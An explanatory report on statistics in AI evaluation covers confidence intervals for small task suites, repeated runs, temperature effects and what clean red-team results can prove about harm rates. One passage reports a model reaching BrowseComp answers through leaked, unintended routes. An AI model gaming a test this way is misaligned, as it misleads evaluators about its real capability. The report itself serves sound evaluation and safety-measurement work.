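# Statistical Skills in AI Evaluation Teams: What the Work Requires and Where Practice Falls Short

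## What an evaluation score estimates and why it varies

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. An evaluation team gives the model a set of tasks (the task suite), grades each attempt at a task (a run), and averages the grades into a score.

Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test their models before and after release, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. Governments have their own teams, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Independent organisations such as METR also test models. Developers publish their results in a model report, which they usually call a system card. Buyers also rely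 on evaluation results when deciding which AI systems to procure and how to use them, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions.

The highest-stakes decisions concern safety thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer has promised stronger precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups its tests by the threshold they inform. One threshold concerns AI self-improvement, a model's ability to advance AI research. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's list of five tests for this threshold. In one, the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause. In another, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. Because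 the two models were classified differently, it matters how much their scores could have varied by chance.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold often takes considerable judgement as well as a score. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, and described the model as not close to substituting for its research staff, which cannot be read directly from a test score. Some tasks do have numerical cut-offs. According to *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up in one experimental set-up, on a task with a threshold of 100-fold. By the same account, Anthropic's decision then rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people, which is a very small sample.

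### From task suite to published claim

In an invented example, a team wants to know how well a model repairs broken computer programs. It has 100 such programs, each with an automatic check that shows whether a repair works. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, sets out the steps such a team would follow, nearly all of which involve a statistical choice.

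The team first decides what it wants to measure and which tasks can represent it. It then has to hold some tasks back for the final score, because tuning prompts and settings on the same tasks it reports will tend to overstate the result. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a few more for early exploration, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. This team keeps 20 programs for the final score, which already limits how precise that score can be.

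Next, the team chooses a temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and decides how many times to run each task. NAAIMES notes that outputs still vary at a temperature of zero, for instance because of the way a provider processes requests in batches. Suppose the team runs every task once on Monday, and the model passes 14 of the 20. On Tuesday the team repeats the test with nothing changed, and the model passes 12.

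Grading is simple here because each program has its own check. Where no such check exists, teams often use a second language model as the judge, and they need to compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Even a factual test can require choices about grading. In the changelog to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a web-search test, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. It marked all three wrong without rerunning the problems. For a version of the test with several copies of the model working together, it found 11 such answers, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both corrections are tiny, but they follow different rules. If Anthropic had also rerun the first three problems with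 the leaks blocked, the model might have got some of them right.

The score also depends on how the team combines its runs. Suppose the model repaired 11 of the 20 programs on both days and 15 on at least one. The same answers score 75% if a task counts when any attempt succeeds, 65% if the team averages the two days, and 55% if a task counts only when both attempts succeed. The 75% figure is suited to judging what the model can do given a second try, and the 55% figure to judging whether anyone can rely on it.

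In the last step, the team turns a record, such as "The model repaired 14 of these 20 programs on Monday," into a claim, such as "The model repairs 70% of faulty programs." The claim is an estimate that goes well beyond the record. The team must also decide which day's figure to publish, preferably before seeing either. For this reason, NAAIMES counts preregistration (fixing the experiments and a draft report in advance) as best practice. It also calls for evaluators to report results with a measure of their uncertainty.

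### Two sources of variation

Monday and Tuesday used the same 20 tasks, so the difference between 14 and 12 came entirely from how the model happened to answer. Suppose the model always repairs 10 of the programs, never repairs 4, and repairs each of the other 6 half the time. The team cannot see this from one day's results. Such a model passes 13 tasks on average, but it passes exactly 14 on about 23% of days and exactly 12 on another 23%. Chance alone could therefore produce Tuesday's drop, without a fault in the model or a change at the provider.

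The other source of variation is the choice of tasks in the suite. If the team had kept a different 20 of its 100 programs, it might have drawn 12 that the model always repairs, or 7. Anthropic's post *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes this as the "luck of the draw". The post summarises *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper by the Anthropic researcher Evan Miller. The paper splits the score on each task into the average the model would reach over endless attempts at that task and a random remainder specific to each attempt. The two parts contribute separately to the uncertainty of the final score.

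The two sources of variation have different remedies. Running the same tasks more times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but only adding tasks reduces the variation that comes from which tasks were drawn. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to steady the score unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn a task the model passes 40% of the time into one it always fails.

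### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The score itself is a mean:

mean = (sum of the task scores) ÷ (number of tasks)

The standard error is the standard deviation that this mean would show if the team repeated the measurement many times. With one score per task, and tasks unrelated to one another, the team can estimate it from a single day's data:

standard error = (standard deviation of the task scores) ÷ √(number of tasks)

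On Monday the task scores were fourteen 1s and six 0s. Their standard deviation is 0.47. Dividing that by the square root of 20, which is 4.47, gives a standard error of about 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Monday's interval runs from about 49% to 91% and Tuesday's from 38% to 82%. Twenty tasks are too few for this calculation to be reliable, but the rough size of the intervals is right. A two-task difference is negligible compared with intervals that wide.

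The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of repeated samples in which the method should produce an interval containing the true value, not the probability that any particular interval contains it. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. A method labeled 95% can have coverage of only 85%, which means its intervals miss the true value three times as often as users expect.

A score's range also matters when the score is compared with a threshold. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that repairs more than 75% of such programs, Monday's 70% would fall below that threshold, but 75% would be well inside the interval. Real disputes can involve similar uncertainty. METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3. Days later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross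 its autonomy threshold. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could be confident in that judgment after METR's report. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability, so the objection has some force but is not decisive.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The "true value" that an evaluation score estimates can be either benchmark accuracy, the model's expected score on exactly the tasks in the suite, or generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of tasks that the suite is taken to represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues draw this distinction formally in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026).

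In the invented case, the benchmark accuracy is 65%, because the model is certain to pass ten of the 20 programs and has an even chance on six others, for an expected 13 passes. The generalized accuracy, the model's expected score on faulty programs of this sort in general, is unknown. Monday's 70% is a reasonable estimate of either, but the intervals differ because "repeated samples" means fresh answers to the same 20 programs for benchmark accuracy, and fresh answers to 20 new programs for generalized accuracy.

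| | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One run per task | about 6 points | about 10.5 points (Monday's estimate) |
| Very many runs per task | close to 0 | about 9 points |

Only the six uncertain programs contribute to the figures for benchmark accuracy, and with enough runs the team can estimate benchmark accuracy almost exactly. It cannot do the same for generalized accuracy, because after a year of daily runs it would still have only 20 programs. The team also cannot calculate the 6 points from Monday's results alone, because it cannot tell from a single run which passes were lucky.

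The standard error computed earlier, 10.5 points, applies to generalized accuracy. A team that uses it for a claim about benchmark accuracy gets an interval that is too wide. In this example, the nominal 95% interval would contain 65% on every possible day, so its actual coverage would be 100%. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A team that runs 20 tasks hundreds of times and presents the resulting narrow interval as its uncertainty about program repair in general will be badly overconfident. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the Keller publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

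Anthropic argues that the quantity of interest is generalized accuracy, the average over all possible questions. NIST leaves the choice between generalized and benchmark accuracy to the evaluator and the purpose, while granting that evaluators often want to draw conclusions about more than the questions they tested. NIST's position seems better. A developer who wants to know whether an update broke anything on a fixed checklist needs benchmark accuracy. A claim about dangerous capability almost always needs generalized accuracy, because the concern is what the model can do beyond the 20 test programs.

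Generalized accuracy depends on Miller's assumption that the tasks are random draws from a population, which he calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. In reality, people write or collect the tasks, and they favour ones that are easy to write and grade. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading encourages this. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks are drawn, but not for this bias in how they are selected.

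The UK's AISI recently had GPT-6.2 Astra make 12 attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in every time, once in 5 hours 18 minutes and typically in about 15 hours. The 12 runs are good evidence about this model on this network, but they contain no information about how results vary between networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless warned that a portion of British businesses' networks could be open to compromise. That may well be sound advice, but generalising from one network to many depends on expert judgement about how typical Zero Energy is, and more runs of the same test could not strengthen that generalisation.

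### Three meanings of a "gap"

Critics of AI evaluation often speak of a gap in statistical practice, which can refer to three different failings. Evaluators may not know a method, they may know it but not use it because they lack time, money or interest, or they may do the calculation but leave it out of the published report.

Most published criticism concerns what evaluators report or which methods they use. Miller writes that error bars are "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests, and NIST remarks that evaluators do not commonly use a certain family of statistical models. Ignorance could explain both omissions, but neither observation shows that evaluators lacked the knowledge.

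Published error estimates can be a poor guide to an evaluation team's statistical skill. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, so a survey that counted reports with intervals would have credited it, but Miller found faults in them. The report applied a formula for pass-or-fail scores to tests with partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide. Its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored the link between questions about the same passage. Meta's researchers may not have known better, or they may have chosen one simple formula for every test, and readers can't tell which from the report. An evaluator can also publish a correct standard error without being able to explain it, because Inspect, an open-source evaluation program from AISI, has a built-in function that computes it.

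Each failing therefore needs its own evidence. Anyone can check reporting by reading model reports and counting the omissions. To find out which statistical methods a team used, a researcher needs its analysis code, run logs or internal write-ups, which outsiders seldom see. The direct way to measure evaluators' knowledge is to give them problems to solve. Job advertisements are a weaker guide, since they list the skills an employer asked for, which may differ from those of the people it hired.

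## Confidence intervals on small task suites

The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly on small task suites. Suppose a model passes 17 of 20 tasks, a score of 85%. When every task is pass or fail, the standard error has a short formula:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

The standard error here is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20), or about 0.08. The interval therefore runs from about 69% to 101%, although a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

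Trimming the top of the interval to 100% still leaves the bottom wrong. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows that curve closely. The average of only 20 scores near the top of the scale doesn't, because it has much more room to vary downwards than upwards. The formula also uses the observed score in place of the unknown true accuracy, so a score that is high by luck produces a misleadingly small standard error.

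Suites this small are common because good tasks are expensive to write. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025; CLT stands for central limit theorem) gives several examples. One mathematics competition used as a test has 15 problems, and MLE-bench has 75 data-science competitions. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, so reporting results by category splits even a fairly large suite into tiny ones.

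### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, does not take its standard error from the observed score. An evaluator considers each possible true accuracy, works out the standard error that a model with that accuracy would have, and keeps the accuracy if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. At a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error on 20 tasks is 10.7 points, and 1.96 times that just reaches the observed 85%. At a true accuracy just under 95%, the standard error is only about 5 points, and the observed score is again right at the limit. With k passes in n tasks and z = 1.96, the two limits are:

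(k + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4) ÷ (n + z²)

For 17 passes in 20 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is 79.4% plus or minus 15.4 points, or about 64% to 95%. Its centre is below the observed 85% because the formula in effect adds about four imaginary tasks, half of them passes. This pulls the interval noticeably towards 50% with 20 tasks and hardly at all with 2,000.

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would pass 17 or more of the 20 tasks only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which a model would pass 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Software can read both limits off the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers:

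lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

For 17 in 20 these are Beta(17, 4) and Beta(18, 3), which give about 62% to 97%.

Bayesian evaluators also use the Beta distribution, but they start with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe about the accuracy before the test. They update it with the results to get the posterior. If the prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the middle 95% of it is their interval. For 17 in 20, the posterior is Beta(18, 4) and the interval is about 64% to 95%. They can then say that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being inside the interval, which an ordinary confidence interval does not allow, but a poor prior makes that probability unreliable.

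Many teams use the bootstrap instead. A computer draws 20 scores at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. The table compares all five methods, including their results for a model that passes no tasks.

| Method | 17 passes in 20 | 0 passes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 69% to 101% | 0% to 0% |
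| Bootstrap | 70% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 64% to 95% | 0% to 16% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 62% to 97% | 0% to 17% |
| Beta posterior | 64% to 95% | 0.1% to 16% |

### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested whether these methods achieve their nominal coverage by simulating evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four suite sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for a total of 80,000 sets.

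The Wilson and Beta intervals reached nominal coverage even on the small suites. The usual interval and the bootstrap still fell short at 100 tasks, where the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clopper-Pearson intervals had enough coverage but were wider than necessary.

The usual interval fails on three tasks largely because models often pass all of them or fail all of them. If true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model is equally likely to pass 0, 1, 2 or 3 tasks, so it passes all or fails all half the time. The standard error is then zero, and the interval is a single point that misses the true accuracy. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 50%. The share of all-or-nothing results drops to 18% with 10 tasks and 2% with 100.

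The design of this simulation favours the Beta interval. The true accuracies came from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage is correct. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with accuracies bunched around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small suites, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly as the suites grew.

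Kylie Anglin reached a similar ranking in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Anglin fixed the true accuracy at six values from 50% to 95% and varied the sample size from 10 to 250. At high accuracies and with fewer than 50 cases, the usual interval often had coverage below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less. The bootstrap was also erratic. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson did well, and so did the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two passes and two failures to the data and then applies the usual formula. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple.

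She also treats Clopper-Pearson as a reasonable choice, while Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide. The extra width keeps its coverage from ever falling below 95%, whereas Wilson's coverage is about 95% on average but can fall below that at particular accuracies. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 95% passes 20 of 20 tasks about 36% of the time. The usual interval misses the true accuracy whenever that happens, so its coverage is 64%. The Wilson interval misses when the model passes 17 or fewer, which leaves coverage of 92%, and Clopper-Pearson has coverage of 98%.

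The usual interval can perform worse on real results than on evenly spread ones. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, based its simulated success rates on test data in which the rates fell into two clusters. With three runs per task set-up, a number the study describes as typical for such agents, the usual interval had 25% coverage and the Wilson interval had about 95%. The usual interval's coverage was low because so many sets of three runs were all successes or all failures.

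### How many tasks the usual interval needs

Miller recommends the usual interval and Bowyer and colleagues argue against it, but both accept it for large suites. Miller considers it sound for any score with finite variance, provided there are "a large number of questions", but does not say how many that is. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for suites of thousands of tasks and reject it below a few hundred. They give no exact cut-off, because the size at which the approximation becomes good depends on the case and is hard to judge in advance.

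Both papers advise evaluators to publish error bars, and neither recommends the bootstrap for a plain average. Miller calls it unnecessary unless the team has sampled its tasks in a complicated way or is estimating something more complicated than a mean. Bowyer and colleagues reject it because its coverage on small suites is too low.

The real conflict is over suites of roughly one hundred to a few hundred tasks. One of Miller's examples is an invented score of 83.6% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 tasks. For 137 passes, which is almost that score, the usual interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. The intervals differ by less than one percentage point at either end, which would rarely change a decision.

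When the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%, however, even several hundred tasks may be too few for the usual formula to be accurate. Bandana Kaur, a researcher at the security vendor APIsec, uses a figure from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The model card recorded four responses worse than a standard refusal on 328 prompts, for which Kaur calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The usual formula gives 0.03% to 2.4%, so its upper limit, the one that matters for a safety claim, is more than a fifth lower. The approximation is poor here because only four prompts produced the rarer outcome.

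Bowyer and colleagues' rule is better for pass-or-fail scores. The Wilson interval takes one line of code in SciPy, a standard Python library, and it converges to the usual interval as the suite grows. A team that always uses it loses nothing and never has to decide whether its suite is large enough for the usual interval. Miller's formula applies more widely because it also handles partial credit, which the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas do not.

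### Scores other than pass or fail

On a small suite with partial credit, a team can replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, because the standard error is itself an estimate. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 tasks and 2.05 for 30. This works if the average is roughly normally distributed, but fails when scores cluster at one end of the scale. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that if every score is zero, both the Student interval and the ordinary bootstrap interval shrink to a single point.

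Intervals that rely only on the known range of the scores do not collapse in this way, but they are very wide. With 20 tasks, one standard version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, extends 30 points on either side of the score. If that is too wide to be useful, the team needs more tasks.

Some measures are not averages. A team testing an automatic grader that flags harmful outputs, for example, may report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged outputs that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful outputs that the grader flagged). *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for running evaluations, uses the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores and offers the bootstrap for other measures, with a corrected version called BCa for skewed ones. Anglin found that BCa improved coverage for simple proportions but still had problems when the sample was small and the score was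 high.

Two repairs to the F1 interval did better in simulations. Both add one imaginary case to each of four counts: outputs correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly passed and wrongly passed. Anglin then runs the bootstrap as normal. In her simulations, where 10% of cases were positive, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 cases, while the repaired one was almost always at 95%. Bowyer and colleagues instead use the enlarged counts to define a Bayesian posterior, draw 2,000 sets of proportions from it, and calculate F1 for each set. Their interval is the middle 95% of those values, and its coverage was close to nominal.

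### No successes or no harmful outputs

For 0 passes in 20, the usual interval has zero width, as if the team had proved that the model can never do such tasks. A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate could be before a score of zero became surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% for 20 tasks gives:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

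A model with a success rate above about 14% would score zero less than 5% of the time, so 14% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound in the table above is higher, at 17%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The same equation leads to a rule that anyone can apply without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

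upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It gives 15% for 20 tasks, slightly above the exact answer, and 1% for 300 tasks. For a perfect score, the same rule gives a lower bound on the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attacks on AISI's simulated company network, so the lower bound for its success rate on that network is 75% by the rule and 78% by the exact formula.

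### What a clean red-team result can show

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs, and developers often cite the failure of every attempt as evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs, or about one in 174. A model just under that limit could still produce more than 5,000 harmful outputs in a million such requests.

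Kaur then asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate and an acceptable rate half as high. The odds of elevated risk change by this factor after n clean attempts:

((1 − elevated rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ

Suppose the elevated rate is 1 in 100 and someone starts with a 50% probability that the model has elevated risk. Seeing no harmful outputs on 520 prompts multiplies the odds by 0.07, which lowers that probability to about 7%. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 43%, because models with and without the elevated rate would both often produce no harmful outputs on the test.

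Using a halved rate as "acceptable" makes little difference to this conclusion. If the safe model never produced harmful outputs, the factor for 1 in 1,000 would still be 0.59. The table gives Kaur's figures for four harm rates.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of elevated risk tenfold |
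|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough for common harms but much too small for rare ones. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling and finds that, for harm rates below about 1 in 70,000, no clean result within that limit could halve the odds of elevated risk. She doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because the true rates are largely unmeasured. She argues that if one is, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other kinds of evidence.

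She argues that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output, but this is weaker than it sounds because both results are evidence that the model is the safer kind. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a model with elevated risk would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 attempts, so seeing only one also suggests lower risk. Her figures do give the clean result 1.4 times the weight at that rate.

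The calculation also depends on conditions that real tests may not meet. It assumes the prompts are independent, but many benchmark prompts are variations on the same template and so provide less information. It also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur stresses that without some argument connecting the test prompts to real use, a clean result places no limit on the harm rate after release. She found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks differed markedly from 9,089 real user queries, but those queries came from ordinary use, and she had no comparable collection of real attacks.

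Kaur proposes better testing rather than more prompts. Suppose skilled testers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed testing campaign would then cut the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the testers would succeed 90% of the time against both, their failure would not change the odds. A developer therefore has to measure how often its testers succeed against a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur reports that almost no developers publish this rate. She also warns that a campaign of a hundred linked attempts counts as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last.

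Kaur's employer, a security vendor, may benefit if developers decide that standard benchmarks are not enough. Anyone can check the mathematics, which she describes as elementary. But the harm rates are assumptions, and the 90% and 10% are illustrations, so the strength of the case for skilled campaigns depends on the success rates that developers measure.

### Choosing an interval

A team should choose its interval method, like the rest of its plan, before it sees the scores. The steps below assume that each task has one score and that the tasks are unrelated. Repeated runs and related tasks need the adjustments in the next section.

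1. If the scores are pass or fail and the model has both passed and failed some tasks, use the Wilson interval at any suite size. The Beta interval is an equally good choice for a team that wants to make probability statements and will publish its prior.
2. If coverage must not fall below 95% at any true accuracy, for instance because the score decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, use Clopper-Pearson and accept the extra width.
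3. If every task passed or every task failed, report the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, or 3 ÷ n as a quick approximation, together with the number of tasks.
4. If tasks earn partial credit, use the usual interval on suites of several hundred tasks or more, and the Student multiplier on smaller ones. If nearly all the scores are at one end of the scale, neither is reliable, and the team should use an interval based on the range of the scores or add tasks.
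5. If the measure is not an average, as with F1, use the Bayesian method or the bootstrap with added imaginary cases.

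## Repeated runs and related tasks

Every interval in the previous section assumes that the scores are independent, meaning that one result does not help predict another. Repeated runs and clusters of related tasks are common, and both break this assumption. If a team runs each task several times, the results for one task resemble each other because the task is equally hard every time. If the suite contains several questions about one passage, a model that misreads the passage will often get several of them wrong. In either case, 100 scores contain less information than scores from 100 unrelated tasks would, and an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

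### Between-task and within-task variance

Suppose a team draws n tasks at random and runs each one K times. The model passes a given task with probability x, which differs from task to task. The variance of x across tasks is the between-task variance. The result of a single run on a given task also varies by chance, with variance x(1 − x). The average of x(1 − x) over all tasks is the within-task variance.

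Averaging K runs of a task divides the variance due to luck by K and leaves x as it was. Luck averages out to zero on every task, however hard, so it is uncorrelated with x and the two variances simply add up. Averaging over n tasks then divides the total by n:

variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ K) ÷ n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller illustrates the formula with tasks whose pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a between-task variance of 1/12. The within-task variance is the average of x − x², where x is a task's pass probability, or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one run per task, the two sum to 1/4. A second run halves the within-task term, so the sum falls by a third, to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The table continues the calculation and adds the standard error for 100 tasks.

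| Runs per task | Between-task + within-task ÷ K | Reduction in variance | Standard error, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 33% | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 56% | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 1/10 | 60% | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 67% | 2.9 points |

Repeated runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the variance between tasks remains. The interval also shrinks more slowly than the variance. Four runs halve the variance but narrow the interval by only 29%.

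Real suites rarely have evenly spread difficulty, but a team can estimate the within-task and between-task variance from as few as two runs. A task with pass probability x gives different results in two runs with probability 2x(1 − x), so the within-task variance is half the share of tasks whose result changed. In the invented program-repair test, 4 of the 20 programs changed between Monday and Tuesday, which gives 0.10. The variance of the 20 two-day averages is 0.187, which includes half of the within-task variance, so the between-task variance is about 0.137. On these rough estimates, unlimited runs would cut the variance of a one-day score by only 42%.

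*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task share of the total variance. It is 1/3 in Miller's example and about 0.58 for the 20 programs. A value near 1 means the model passes and fails the same tasks almost every time, so more runs would waste money.

### Choosing the number of runs

Miller's rule is to choose K so that the within-task variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-task variance. In his example, K has to be much larger than 2. The rule is sensible for a team with a fixed suite, but it ignores the option of running more tasks instead. When the goal is to estimate generalized accuracy, running a new task always adds more information than rerunning an old one. If difficulty is evenly spread, 400 runs give a standard error of 3.5 points when divided among 100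 tasks and 2.5 points when divided among 400.

New tasks are often much more expensive than runs, however, since somebody has to write and check them. A standard result from survey sampling gives the number of runs that gets the most precision for the budget:

best K = √((cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run) × (within-task variance ÷ between-task variance))

If a new task costs 50 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task, K, is 10 in Miller's example and 6 for the 20 programs. If the team already has unused tasks, adding one costs almost nothing, and the team should run each task once. This trade-off doesn't apply to benchmark accuracy, which only more runs can estimate more precisely. The number of runs also affects how small a difference between models a test can detect.

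In practice, K tends to be small. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of command-line tasks for AI agents, requires at least five runs per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). If task difficulty were evenly spread, five runs would remove 53% of the variance, and no number of runs could remove more than 67%.

For some multiple-choice tests, a team can avoid repeated runs. If the model must answer in its first word, and the team can see the probability the model assigned to each possible word, the probability of the correct answer can serve as the score. A model that gives the correct letter a 70% chance scores 0.7 on that question. Miller points out that this removes the within-task variance, as if K were infinite. This method doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, or for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools.

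### Mistakes in combining runs

The correct method is to average the runs of each task, then calculate the standard error from those averages as if each were a single score. For the 20 programs over two days, the score is 65% and the standard error is 9.7 points.

Pooling all 40 runs as if they were 40 separate tasks gives the wrong standard error. The pass-or-fail formula gives √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40), or 7.5 points, and the mistake grows with every added run. After 100 days the team would have 2,000 results and a pooled standard error of 1.1 points. If the model always repairs ten of the programs, repairs six half the time and never repairs four, as the first section supposed, the correct figure would still be about 9 points, so the pooled interval would be roughly eight times too narrow. The pooled figure is also wrong for benchmark accuracy, for which the same pass rates give a standard error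 of only 0.6 points.

Another mistake is to run the whole suite several times and report the standard deviation of the scores as the total uncertainty. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls variation within a task "prediction noise" and variation between tasks "data noise", and notes that repeated runs on the same questions reveal only prediction noise. Only prediction noise matters when the goal is to measure accuracy on the benchmark itself, but Wang considers this the right goal only in special cases, such as a driving test with public questions or a list of famous unsolved math problems.

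### Why a lower temperature does not help

Lowering the temperature reduces within-task variance, but Miller shows that it can raise between-task variance by the same amount. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with one word, and its pass probabilities are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it always passes the questions it used to pass more than half the time and always fails the rest. The within-task variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, and the team can no longer reduce it by running the test again.

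Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If pass probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the true average is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero.

Agents show both problems. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software issues. They put each model into two scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools, and ran each combination ten times at the model's usual temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2's hardly changed (63.5% and 63.8%). Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread between runs for any of the six combinations.

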